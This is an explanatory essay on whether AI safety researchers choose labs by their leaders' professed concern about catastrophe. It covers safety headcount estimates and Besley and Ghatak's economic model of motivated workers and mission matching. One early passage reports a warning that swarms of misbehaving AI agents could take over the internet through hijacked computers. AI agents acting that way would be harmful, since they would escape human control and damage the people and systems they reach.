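# How AI Safety Researchers Sort Themselves Between Labs According to Leaders' Professed Concern About Risk

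## The link between leaders' beliefs and safety staff, and why it is hard to read

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what their makers intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. They work at universities, charities, governments and AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems. A researcher with the right skills can often choose among several labs. The labs' leaders differ in how much they have said over the years about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale or escapes human control. Many safety researchers say they prefer a lab whose leaders take that risk seriously.

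Economists call it sorting when workers end up at particular employers because of their values. Sorting makes it hard to tell how a leader's beliefs affect safety. For example, suppose two labs each employ 1,000 people. The head of the first has warned about catastrophic risk for years, and 100 of its staff work on safety. The head of the second never raises the subject, and 10 of its staff work on safety. At least three different histories could have produced those numbers, so the difference of 90 can't be attributed with confidence to the first leader's concern.

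When one lab's leader professes more concern about AI risk than a second lab's leader, and the first lab also has more safety researchers, the link could have several explanations. Perhaps the first leader funded 100 safety posts and the second funded only 10. Perhaps both leaders were willing to spend about the same, but researchers who worry about AI applied to the first lab, turned down offers from the second, or left the second for the first. Or the staff may have influenced the leader. The leader of a lab that hired many safety researchers early on hears their worries every week, doesn't want them to quit, and may in time start repeating those worries in public.

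The first two histories correspond to two channels through which leaders' concern raises safety headcount (the number of people whose main job is making AI systems safe). In the demand channel, concerned leaders create and fund more safety posts. In the supply channel, more researchers want to work for them. Someone who only wants to predict where safety researchers work doesn't need to tell the channels apart, because the leader's concern adds staff at that lab in both. The distinction matters to someone who hopes to increase the total amount of safety work by changing a leader's mind. A new post can bring a new person into the field, whereas a researcher who moves from the second lab to the first widens the gap between their safety headcounts by two without adding anyone to the field. If the third history were the only explanation, changing the leader's mind would not add safety staff anywhere.

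Real labs will mix all of these, because a hire takes both an open post and a person willing to fill it.

### Four labs and what their leaders say

Comparisons of safety staffing most often cover four companies. Their leaders' professed concern, meaning what they say publicly about catastrophic risk whatever they privately believe, is easy to compare because the leaders of all four spoke about it in the same week of September 2026.

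Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI staff who thought OpenAI was too relaxed about safety, according to the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*. It is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that labs must slow down how fast they improve their models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

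OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied on 12 September, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes the Gemini models. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, also wrote on social media that he agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

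xAI is Elon Musk's lab and makes the Grok models. Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. Musk's contribution on 12 September was three words long, "Dario is right", and Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers.

Amodei's statement is the most informative because he described a particular danger and put a date on it. The other three leaders endorsed a remedy, which they could do for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) treated the consensus as news because these people seldom agree. But if all four now profess concern, their present level of professed concern cannot explain differences in staffing between their labs. That week's posts also could not have caused the headcounts given below, which date from 2025 and March 2026.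 Researchers who chose a lab before September 2026 were going by an older record. Amodei has a long one, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he traces his work on AI risk back to 2016.

Leaders also profess different things to different audiences. Six weeks after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic filed its prospectus, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". A researcher weighing a job offer probably reads the essay, while an investor reads the prospectus. Critics also doubt the essay itself, which the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya called a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, takes the labs' warnings seriously but grants that people can reasonably accuse the companies of marketing,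 or of seeking regulation that suits them. A leader's sincerity matters less for sorting than for the demand channel. Researchers can only respond to what they see and hear, so a persuasive performance would attract them too, at least until they had worked at the lab for a while. But safety posts cost money, and a leader who is only performing has less reason to pay for them.

Events in the same weeks give some support to the third history, in which staff influence the leader. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that drew 159 million views, by Newton's account. Amodei's essay appeared five days later. Berkowitz cautions that it was not necessarily a direct response, and Amodei may well have started the essay, which runs to 3,800 words and includes a three-step plan, before Coxon quit. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first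 and largest stage of building a model, so the pressure on a leader need not come from safety staff. In October International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described researchers at both companies who want a bigger say on safety, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who had joined public campaigns to influence policy. These events make it plausible that staff affect what leaders say and when. They are much weaker evidence that staff made an unworried leader worried, because Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

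### Who counts as safety staff

A safety headcount can include at least four kinds of job. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend, and many counts group them with interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. Red-teamers attack a model to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. Trust-and-safety staff deal with abuse by users, such as fraud or harassment. Policy staff work on company and government rules.

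The choice among these also affects how strong the link appears. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs a trust-and-safety team whatever its chief executive thinks about catastrophe, and the people who apply for those jobs may not care much about the chief executive's views. Leaders' beliefs probably matter most in alignment research, both for whom a company hires and for who applies. A broad count therefore weakens the apparent link by including many posts that would exist anyway, while a narrow count can miss people whom a worried leader did hire, for example to test models for dangerous abilities.

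Olson (2026) published the best-known broad count, a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading labs, in her March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat also fairly criticizes the estimate for not defining "safety role".

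*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a narrower count. Across the whole field, including companies, universities and charities, it counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. (Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.) The three labs it lists among technical organizations add up to only 85, less than a quarter of Olson's total for four labs. It has no entry for xAI.

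The table lists the post's figures for each lab, with total staff where available. Olson's February column gives Anthropic roughly 2,000 employees, and Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gives OpenAI about 4,500 in March. The table's last column is a version of safety share, which is safety headcount divided by the lab's total staff.

| Lab | Technical safety, 2025 | Governance, 2025 | Sum | All staff, early 2026 | Technical safety as share of staff |
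|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no entry | 40 | about 2,000 | about 2% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | 40 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | 25 | about 4,500 | about 0.3% |
| xAI | no entry | no entry | – | – | – |

The shares are rough and probably too low, because each is a 2025 count divided by an early 2026 total, and the companies were growing fast.

Readers of the LessWrong post soon disputed its figures for individual labs. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had "40+ people now", and another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The author explained that each figure was an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and that it covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The author conceded that the guesses could be too low, and that the method misses staff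 who work on safety only some of the time, who might be numerous at a large lab. A third reader noticed that the post had raised the figures for past years since an earlier edition, and suggested that if the pattern held, the present count might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author attributed the revisions partly to a wider list of organizations and partly to a change in the model.

The model gives each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding, so it lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This has little effect on a rough total for the whole field today, but it means nobody can use the dataset to check whether a lab's safety staff grew after its leader became more outspoken, which is the comparison we would most like to make.

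### How the ranking changes with the measure

Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff to Google DeepMind's 30, with OpenAI well behind. That order fits the idea that the lab with the most outspoken leader has the most safety researchers. If governance staff are included, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie at 40. If the commenter was right that Google DeepMind has 40 or more technical staff, it at least matches Anthropic on that count and leads once governance staff are added. But that lead may exist only because the governance list has no entry for Anthropic, which does employ policy people (Berkowitz quotes its public policy chief, Sarah Heck). OpenAI comes third on all of these counts, though a broader definition of safety staff might change that.

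Mentat mentions roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It gives no source for these figures, and they may not be Olson's, so they are best treated as unconfirmed. If OpenAI did have 200 safety staff, that would be more than any other lab in Olson's tally and about 4.4% of its employees. Anthropic has fewer than half as many employees, so it would need only 90 safety staff to have a larger share. OpenAI could then truthfully advertise that it ranked first by headcount, and Anthropic that it ranked first by share.

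Headcount better reflects how much safety work a lab can do, while safety staff's share of all employees better reflects the priority leaders give that work. But the share also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of open posts at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers the safety share even if no safety researcher leaves. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and would have to expand its safety staff by nearly 80% to keep the share at its March level.

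Other measures avoid some of these problems but have their own. Job postings are public and dated, and Denain and Hutcheson put research at 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. But they do not separate safety research from other research, and they warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or to none. Another LessWrong post, *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, counts publications instead of people. It used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other. These counts cover only what each lab chooses to publish, and they compare blog posts from two labs with papers from a third.

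### What leaders say about hiring

Even good headcounts cannot show which channel produced them, but leaders' own remarks give a first indication. On the demand side, Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always put a substantial fraction of its efforts into studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. He gave no number. One would be useful given Olson's 3.4% average for the four labs, although "efforts" could include computing power and the time of staff outside safety roles.

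In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and he reports that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. Two years earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had similarly written, from outside the company, that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic attract researchers.

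A chief executive has obvious reasons to believe that people join for the company's virtues, and candidates have reasons to encourage that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates who want to show they fit Anthropic's culture will cite its safety practices whether or not those practices decided their choice. Amodei was also writing about recruits in general, most of whom presumably do not work on safety.

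If the account is even partly right, though, the supply and demand channels are linked across labs. When researchers turn down a lab because of its safety practices, its leaders respond by paying for better ones. Researchers' preference for Anthropic would then increase demand for safety staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This would narrow the gap in safety staff between the labs, so comparing their headcounts would understate how much the researchers' choices had mattered.

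## How workers who care about a mission match with employers who share it

Amodei's account of recruiting assumes that researchers care what a lab stands for and choose between job offers accordingly. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005), two economists at the London School of Economics, worked out the consequences of that assumption for other kinds of employer. They were thinking mainly of charities, schools and public agencies, where a doctor or a teacher may value the success of the employer's mission for its own sake. They call such a worker a motivated agent.

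Besley and Ghatak define a mission as anything about a project that makes some people value its success beyond the money they get from it. It can be what the organization does, how it does it, or who is in charge. A leader's professed concern about AI risk could therefore be part of a lab's mission, even if the lab's daily work were identical to another's. They do not discuss AI labs, so this and the other applications to labs below are inferences from their model.

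### One employer and one worker

The employer has a project that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, on top of any pay. θ is large if the employer shares the worker's mission, smaller if their missions differ, and zero if either cares only about money. Failure is worth nothing to either of them. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit reduces it by more than the last.

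The employer cannot observe effort and so cannot base pay on it. But both sides can see whether the project succeeded. The employer therefore offers a fixed wage plus a bonus b for success. The worker has no savings to forfeit if the project fails, so the fixed wage can't go below some minimum. The employer keeps it at that minimum because a higher fixed wage would not make the worker try harder.

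The worker expects to gain e(b + θ) − e²/2 on top of the fixed wage. A little more effort brings in b + θ and costs e, so the worker stops at

e = b + θ.

An extra 0.1 of motivation has the same effect on effort as an extra 0.1 of bonus, but the employer pays only for the bonus.

The employer keeps π − b when the project succeeds, which happens with probability b + θ. Expected profit is therefore (π − b)(b + θ), minus the fixed wage. A higher bonus makes success more likely but gives away more of the gain. Profit is highest where its derivative, π − θ − 2b, is zero:

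b = (π − θ)/2.

This formula holds when the employer values success more than the worker does and the worker's outside option (their best alternative) is weak. If the worker values success more, the employer pays no bonus and relies on the worker's motivation.

For example, if the minimum wage is 0 and π is 0.6, a matched worker with θ = 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and supplies effort of 0.45. A mismatched worker with θ = 0.1 gets a larger bonus of 0.25 but supplies less effort, 0.35. The employer makes a profit of about 0.20 from the matched worker and 0.12 from the mismatched one.

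A leader's growing worry about catastrophe could affect both π and θ in these formulas. The leader might value successful safety work more, which raises π and belongs to the demand channel. Researchers might become keener on the lab, which raises θ and belongs to the supply channel. Effort equals (π + θ)/2, so raising either by 0.1 adds 0.05 to effort. But raising π by 0.1 raises the bonus by 0.05, while raising θ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. If that held for AI labs, and a lab got more safety work done while paying its safety researchers less than before, the increase would probably be due to the researchers' preferences.

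Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, tested whether motivation and bonuses can substitute for each other. Before the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed students about their politics, and about two weeks later they began randomly assigning them to prepare campaign letters for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Students who worked for the candidate they preferred completed 72% more letters than those who worked for his opponent. Paying 50 cents or a dollar per letter raised output by 13% among matched students and by 86% among mismatched students, recovering more than two-thirds of the output lost to a bad match.

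Compared with students who had no strong political preference, those helping a candidate they supported produced about a quarter more, and those helping a candidate they opposed produced 43% less. Bad matches therefore lowered output more than good matches raised it, which is also the pattern in the model's formulas. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI labs, because a mismatched student was helping a candidate they opposed, whereas a mismatched worker in the model still gains a little from success. If safety researchers are similar to the students, a lab they actively distrust may lose more than a lab they admire gains.

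Carpenter and Gong used random assignment to remove the effect of people choosing their own jobs, but choosing the job may matter more than the mission does. *Do agents care for the mission of their job?* reports a field experiment in which a prosocial mission alone improved the work of only a small group, while letting people choose the mission-oriented job strongly raised performance.

Motivation also matters more when success is hard to measure. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, considers an employer who sees only a signal of success that is correct with probability q. Effort then becomes b(2q − 1) + θ. If the signal is right three times in four, each unit of bonus has half its usual effect, and if it is no better than a coin toss, only motivation, θ, is left. The signal is probably fairly noisy in safety research. A company can count the customers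 a new model brings in, but it can hardly tell which of its researchers prevented an accident.

### When other employers want the same worker

The bonus of 0.15 assumes that the worker has no better option, but an AI researcher usually has one. Suppose that employers who care only about profit value success at 0.8 and have more jobs than there are workers to fill them. They compete for workers by raising the bonus until it reaches 0.8, at which point they make no profit. A worker at one of these employers gets nothing from the mission, supplies effort of 0.8 and is left with 0.32 after the cost of effort.

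The mission-driven employer must now match that 0.32. A worker's net gain is (b + θ)²/2, so b + θ must equal 0.8. For a matched worker with θ = 0.3, the bonus has to rise from 0.15 to 0.5.

| Worker's situation | θ | Bonus | Effort | Employer's profit | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, weak outside option | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mismatched, weak outside option | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
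| Matched, profit-seekers bidding | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Mismatched, profit-seekers bidding | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| At a profit-seeking employer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 |

The bidding more than triples the matched worker's bonus, but the worker still accepts 0.3 less than the profit-seeking employers pay. That gap equals θ and is a compensating wage differential, the pay difference that makes a worker indifferent between a more and a less attractive job, so the worker is no better off than at a profit-seeking employer. As Ghatak puts it, the contract "taxes away" the worker's motivation, because the employer collects the value of that motivation through lower pay.

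The row for a mismatched worker under bidding shows a loss because the employer values success at 0.6 but pays a bonus of 0.7. The employer breaks even only if the worker's θ is at least 0.2. So when workers are scarce, an employer whose mission they don't care about may be unable to hire at all. A lab whose leader is mildly interested in safety might then have few safety staff because researchers would join only for more than the leader is willing to pay. An outsider could easily conclude from the empty posts that the leader didn't want to fill them.

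The discount is less secure when the rival employer has the same mission. For simplicity, Besley and Ghatak assume that there are exactly as many mission-driven employers of each kind as workers who suit them. If two employers with the same mission instead compete for one matched worker, each can offer a bonus of up to 0.6 before making a loss, so the bonus rises to 0.6 and the discount shrinks to 0.2. If they valued success at 0.8, as the profit-seekers do, the discount would disappear. A lab can therefore expect safety researchers to accept lower pay only while few other labs offer the same mission. The next section covers measurements of how much pay people actually give up.

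### Why like ends up with like

Economists call a set of matches stable when no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners for each other. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a set of matches can be stable only if every employer has a worker of its own type (Proposition 2).

In a simple example, two employers have different missions, each with π = 0.6, and two workers each share a different employer's mission. If each worker starts at the wrong employer and outside options are weak, each employer makes a profit of 0.12 and each worker gains 0.06. If the first employer instead hires the worker who shares its mission, its profit rises to 0.20 and that worker's gain rises to 0.10. Both prefer this, so the original matching is unstable.

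The proof shows that competition cannot sustain mismatches by making the right worker too expensive. If two workers cost the same, an employer earns more from the one who shares its mission. If two employers each have the worker who suits the other, the first will keep its worker only if the better match costs more, and the same is true of the second. Each worker would then have to cost more than the other, which is impossible. A similar contradiction rules out a motivated worker staying at a profit-seeking employer while someone who cares only about money works at the mission-driven one.

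This is sorting by values, but much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns what is true, such as how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it. Van den Steen's *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2005) reaches a similar result for beliefs: a manager with strong views about the right course of action attracts employees who share them. Van den Steen argues in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* that this happens because people whose success depends on correct decisions prefer colleagues they trust to make them. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is the main danger may avoid a lab run by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, even if both of them want AI to go well.

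In the matching described so far, everyone can get their first choice without taking it from anyone else. Besley and Ghatak call this horizontal matching. In vertical matching, some workers are more motivated wherever they work, and some employers value success more whoever they hire. The most motivated workers then end up with the employers who value success most, and the remaining workers and employers match with each other. Besley and Ghatak apply this idea to schools, where it results in segregation by quality.

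Whether sorting is horizontal or vertical affects the total amount of safety work. In the horizontal example with weak outside options, two matched workers supply a total effort of 0.9 and two mismatched workers only 0.7, so sorting produces more work. In a vertical example, suppose one employer values success at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, while one worker has θ = 0.3 at either employer and the other has θ = 0.1. If the worker with the higher θ joins the employer that values success more, that worker supplies effort of 0.45 and the other supplies 0.25. If the workers swap employers, each supplies 0.35. The total is 0.7 in both cases, so vertical sorting moves effort toward the employer that values it more without adding any.

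Safety researchers probably sort both horizontally and vertically. Some want to publish openly, while others want access to the most capable models even if they can't share their findings, so different labs can suit them. But a preference for leaders who take catastrophic risk seriously looks mostly vertical, because researchers who share it would rank the labs in roughly the same order. The lab with the least worried leader would then get the least motivated safety staff, although a motivated researcher might do the most good there. Besley and Ghatak suggest giving highly motivated teachers incentives to work under less motivated heads. The equivalent for AI would be to pay committed safety researchers extra to join the labs whose leaders are least worried about risk.

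### Compromise, resistance and trustees

Employers can also change the mission to suit the worker. Besley and Ghatak represent the mission as a point between 0 and 1 and assume that the value of success to each side falls by half the square of the distance between that point and its own ideal. For a lab, 0 might mean putting everything into more capable models and 1 putting everything into safety. Suppose the leader's ideal is 0.2 and the researcher's is 0.8, and that at their own ideals success would be worth π = 0.6 to the leader and θ = 0.3 to the researcher. If the lab follows the leader's ideal, θ is only 0.12, the bonus is 0.24 and effort is 0.36. At the midpoint of 0.5, π falls to 0.555 but θ rises to 0.255. The lab then pays a smaller bonus of 0.15 and gets more effort, 0.405, so its profit rises from 0.13 to 0.16.

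So even a selfish leader would pick the midpoint, provided that the contract can commit the lab to that mission. If it can't, the leader will return to 0.2 once the researcher has started work, and a researcher who expects this won't accept lower pay for the promise. A lab that wants to attract safety researchers with computing power or a say over releases would therefore do better to promise these in a way that is hard to take back. The compromise is still worse than agreement, because a leader and a researcher who both had 0.5 as their ideal would lose nothing by choosing it.

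In the same setup, workers can sort by mission only if employers' missions differ. If a government made every school adopt the same middle-of-the-road curriculum, teachers would have no reason to prefer one school's mission to another's, and matching would not make them work harder. Similarly, if the four leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 then ran their labs the same way, safety researchers would have less reason to choose between them based on safety.

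Motivated workers also make an organization harder to change. When the worker has a weak outside option, the employer's profit is (π + θ)²/4, minus the minimum wage, so the employer gains from a change only if it raises the sum of π and θ. Suppose a lucrative new contract would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7 but lower the matched worker's θ from 0.3 to 0.15. The sum would fall from 0.9 to 0.85 and profit would fall by about a tenth, so the employer would turn the contract down, though it would accept if its workers cared only about money. If profit-seekers were bidding for the worker, the contract would cut profit in half, from 0.08 to 0.04.

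Workers with good outside options therefore have more influence over the mission. At an AI lab, this influence could stop a leader from weakening safety rules for commercial reasons, or stop a leader newly worried about risk from slowing down a lab full of people who joined to build the most capable models. Besley and Ghatak extend the argument to donors, who can demotivate staff by attaching conditions that impose a mission from outside. Investors who pressed a lab to put growth first could have the same effect.

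When the person in charge changes, Besley and Ghatak expect effort to fall at first and then recover as workers who suit the new mission replace those who don't. The US government is a useful test case because a new president can change a department's mission overnight while most of its staff remain. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records to voter registrations and found no sign that career civil servants joined or left according to which party was in power. The paper also followed more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on their contracts were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun.

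The civil servants stayed and did slightly worse work. If safety researchers reacted the same way to a change in their leader's views, counting safety staff would miss most of the effect. But safety researchers are more likely to leave, because they can often get an offer from another lab, while civil servants have protected jobs and pensions that encourage them to stay. Some of OpenAI's safety staff did leave, as a later section describes.

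Mission drift is an organization's gradual departure from its original purpose. A worker who fears it won't accept a lower wage for the sake of the mission. Besley and Ghatak see this as a reason to have a board of trustees that protects the mission and a leader who believes in it.

Ghatak explains that a rule can't do the same job because only the manager knows when the socially valuable action is worth its cost. At an AI lab, the costly action might be to delay a model for another month of testing. A chief executive who cares only about money will never delay and will always say the model was safe enough, while one who cares only about safety will always delay. Outsiders see the decision but can't tell whether it was right. A charity can adopt the rule of always taking the social action, and an ordinary company the rule of always taking the commercial one, but both will sometimes be wrong.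 Besley and Ghatak (2017), in *Profit with purpose?*, propose that the organization instead choose managers who care about the social purpose and leave the decision to them.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic fits that third arrangement. But someone still has to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests, so a researcher considering a job there has good reason to ask who that is and who could overrule them. The legal form may be weak protection for the public purpose. Ghatak cites evidence that nonprofit hospitals in California moved toward more profitable patients after the state changed its payment rules.

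### Where AI labs differ from the model

The biggest difference between the model and AI labs is that each employer in the model has one worker. Its results therefore cover who works where, how hard and for what pay, but not how many people each employer hires. One way to connect pay to headcount is through a fixed budget. A lab with $40 million a year for safety salaries could hire 40 researchers at $1 million each, or 50 if they liked the lab enough to accept $800,000.

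Koppel and Regner (2019), in *What drives motivated agents*, suggest that workers may enjoy sharing a mission with one another as well as with their employer. If so, the first safety researchers to join a lab make it more attractive to the next, and a lab with a slightly better reputation early on could end up with many more safety researchers than its rivals.

Another assumption is that everyone can see what everyone else cares about. Researchers can't be sure what a lab's leader believes, and an experiment by Koppel and Regner suggests that they would like to know. It had 108 participants play firms and workers, with part of the firm's profit going to a charity. Workers tried harder when the firm had picked the charity they preferred. When their preferred charity got the money but the firm hadn't chosen it, they did not work significantly harder than when the firm had picked a different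 one. So they responded more to the employer sharing their mission than to the mission benefiting. The effect was small, at most about 0.3 on an effort scale from 0 to 10. It also faded as wages rose, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect at AI labs, where pay is high.

If workers respond to what they think the leader believes, a leader who doesn't care has a reason to pretend. In the model of *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort and Firm Financial Performance* (2025), enough social stigma against firms without a purpose can lead them to spend money hiding that they lack one. Firms can also invest in purpose for purely commercial reasons. In *Optimally designing purpose and meaning at work* (Cabrales and Hauk, 2026), they do so only as far as it raises profits, which it does because employees who find their jobs meaningful work harder. A leader with no strong feelings about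 catastrophe could therefore still profess concern and build a large safety team.

Employers also struggle to tell which workers share their mission. In *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) model firms that each hire two workers without being able to see their motivation, and whose projects succeed only if both workers make an effort. They find that no set of contracts leads motivated and selfish workers to choose different jobs. Firms with valuable projects pay everyone a bonus, the others pay everyone a flat wage, and both kinds of worker apply to both. If 70% of workers are motivated, a firm that pays a flat wage has only a 49% chance of hiring two motivated workers. Sorting between AI labs is likely to be similarly imperfect, because a candidate who mainly wants a well-paid job can learn to talk about AI risk in an interview.

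The 2005 model treats motivation as fixed, but people who join a lab may come to think like their colleagues. In *The Evolution of Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2023) drop sorting and assume that workers join firms at random and are influenced by the people already there. Ghatak describes a later version in which every new worker arrives selfish and some become motivated on the job. A firm that starts with enough motivated workers does best to keep its mission, and over time its whole staff becomes motivated, while a firm that starts with too few ends up with none. Two firms that began on either side of this threshold would come to differ in how motivated their staff were, even though they hired the same kind of people.

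Something similar could happen at AI labs. An engineer might join Anthropic for the pay, spend two years among people who worry about catastrophe, and ask to move to a safety team. Anthropic's safety headcount would rise by one, and a later survey would find an employee who shares the leader's concern about safety. Only a record of the engineer's views before joining would show that concern about AI risk had nothing to do with the choice of employer.

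## Whether researchers give up pay for a mission

Accepting a lower salary to work at a lab is better evidence that a researcher cares about its mission than praising it in an interview, because the researcher gives up money. Any pay that safety researchers give up to work under leaders who worry about catastrophe should reflect how much they value such leaders, but the amount is hard to interpret. Researchers can have strong preferences even when the pay gap is small, and comparing average salaries at two labs can get even the direction of the gap wrong.

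### What a pay gap measures

Adam Smith observed that public hangmen earned higher wages because the work was unpleasant. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture notes for MIT students, works through the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1986 handbook chapter, which gives an overview of the modern theory of such pay differences. Rosen treats every job as two transactions at once, in which the worker sells labor and buys the job's conditions. In his example, some jobs are clean and others dirty. A lab whose leader worries about AI risk can stand in for the clean job if a researcher would choose such a leader at equal pay.

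Suppose ten equally able researchers differ only in how much salary they would give up to work at a lab whose leaders worry about risk. The first would give up nothing, the second $20,000 a year, the third $40,000, and so on up to $180,000 for the tenth. If such labs have two posts, the ninth and tenth researchers fill them. Pay there must then be $140,000 to $160,000 lower than elsewhere. If the gap were smaller, the eighth researcher would also want a post, and if it were larger, the ninth would not accept one. The table uses the midpoint, $150,000, and gives the equivalent figures for five and eight posts.

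| Posts at labs with worried leaders | Pay gap | Average amount their staff would give up | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150,000 | $170,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $90,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| 8 | $30,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 |

The pay gap depends on the marginal worker, who is nearly indifferent between the two kinds of lab. Everyone with a stronger preference gets a surplus, which economists call a rent. With eight posts, the gap is only $30,000, although the average member of staff would have given up $110,000. An outsider who saw only the gap might conclude that researchers hardly care who leads their lab. MIT OpenCourseWare's (2015) teaching slides on the same model include a similar warning that the measured gap may be very different from what workers would pay on average.

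The rows differ only in the number of posts, and everyone's views stay the same. As a lab grows, it has to recruit people who care less about its mission, so its pay gap shrinks even if its first recruits remain just as committed.

The keenest researchers keep their surplus because the lab can't identify them. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on a related model, assumes that employers don't observe an individual worker's taste for the job's conditions, and so can't offer less to the people who would accept less. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer knows how motivated each worker is and captures the full value of that motivation through lower pay. AI labs are probably between these two cases. An interviewer can learn something about a candidate's views, but a candidate who has shown enthusiasm for the mission has good reason to play it down when discussing salary.

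The number of posts depends on the labs. Taking risk seriously costs a lab something, for instance when it delays a product for more testing. An employer in Rosen's model compares that cost per worker with the pay gap, and provides the better conditions if the gap is larger. Let G(d) be the share of researchers who would give up less than d, and F(d) the share of posts at labs where the mission costs less than d per worker. The market settles at the gap where

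1 − G(d) = F(d),

so that the researchers who want to work at labs with the mission exactly fill the posts there. As in Cabrales and Hauk's model, a leader who is indifferent to catastrophe may therefore run a careful lab for the money, here because enough researchers will take lower pay for it.

### Comparing offers to the same scientist

Rosen's model assumes that all workers are equally able, but real workers differ. Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012) quotes Rosen on the consequence, which is that workers who can earn more "spend" some of that earning power on better conditions. As a result, the worst jobs are often also the lowest paid.

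Suppose a lab with a worried leader pays everyone 10% less than its rival would. Star researchers could earn $1 million at the rival or $900,000 at the first lab, while other researchers could earn $500,000 or $450,000. The stars feel they can afford to take less and join the first lab, and the others join the rival. Average pay is then $900,000 at the first lab and $500,000 at the rival. A comparison of these averages would show the first lab paying 80% more, even though everyone who works there could earn more at the rival.

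Williams describes an early example of this problem, a 1977 study by Robert Lucas that combined US wage data with descriptions of thousands of jobs. Repetitive work paid more, as the theory predicts, but jobs that required physical strength paid less, probably because office workers had skills that the data didn't record. When Charles Brown reviewed the evidence in 1980, he found some clear support for the theory and "an uncomfortable number of exceptions".

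Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a 1999 working paper published in a journal in 2004, accounts for differences in ability by comparing job offers made to the same scientist. Scientists often hold several offers at once. If two offers differ in salary, the scientist's ability can't be the reason, so the difference should reflect the jobs.

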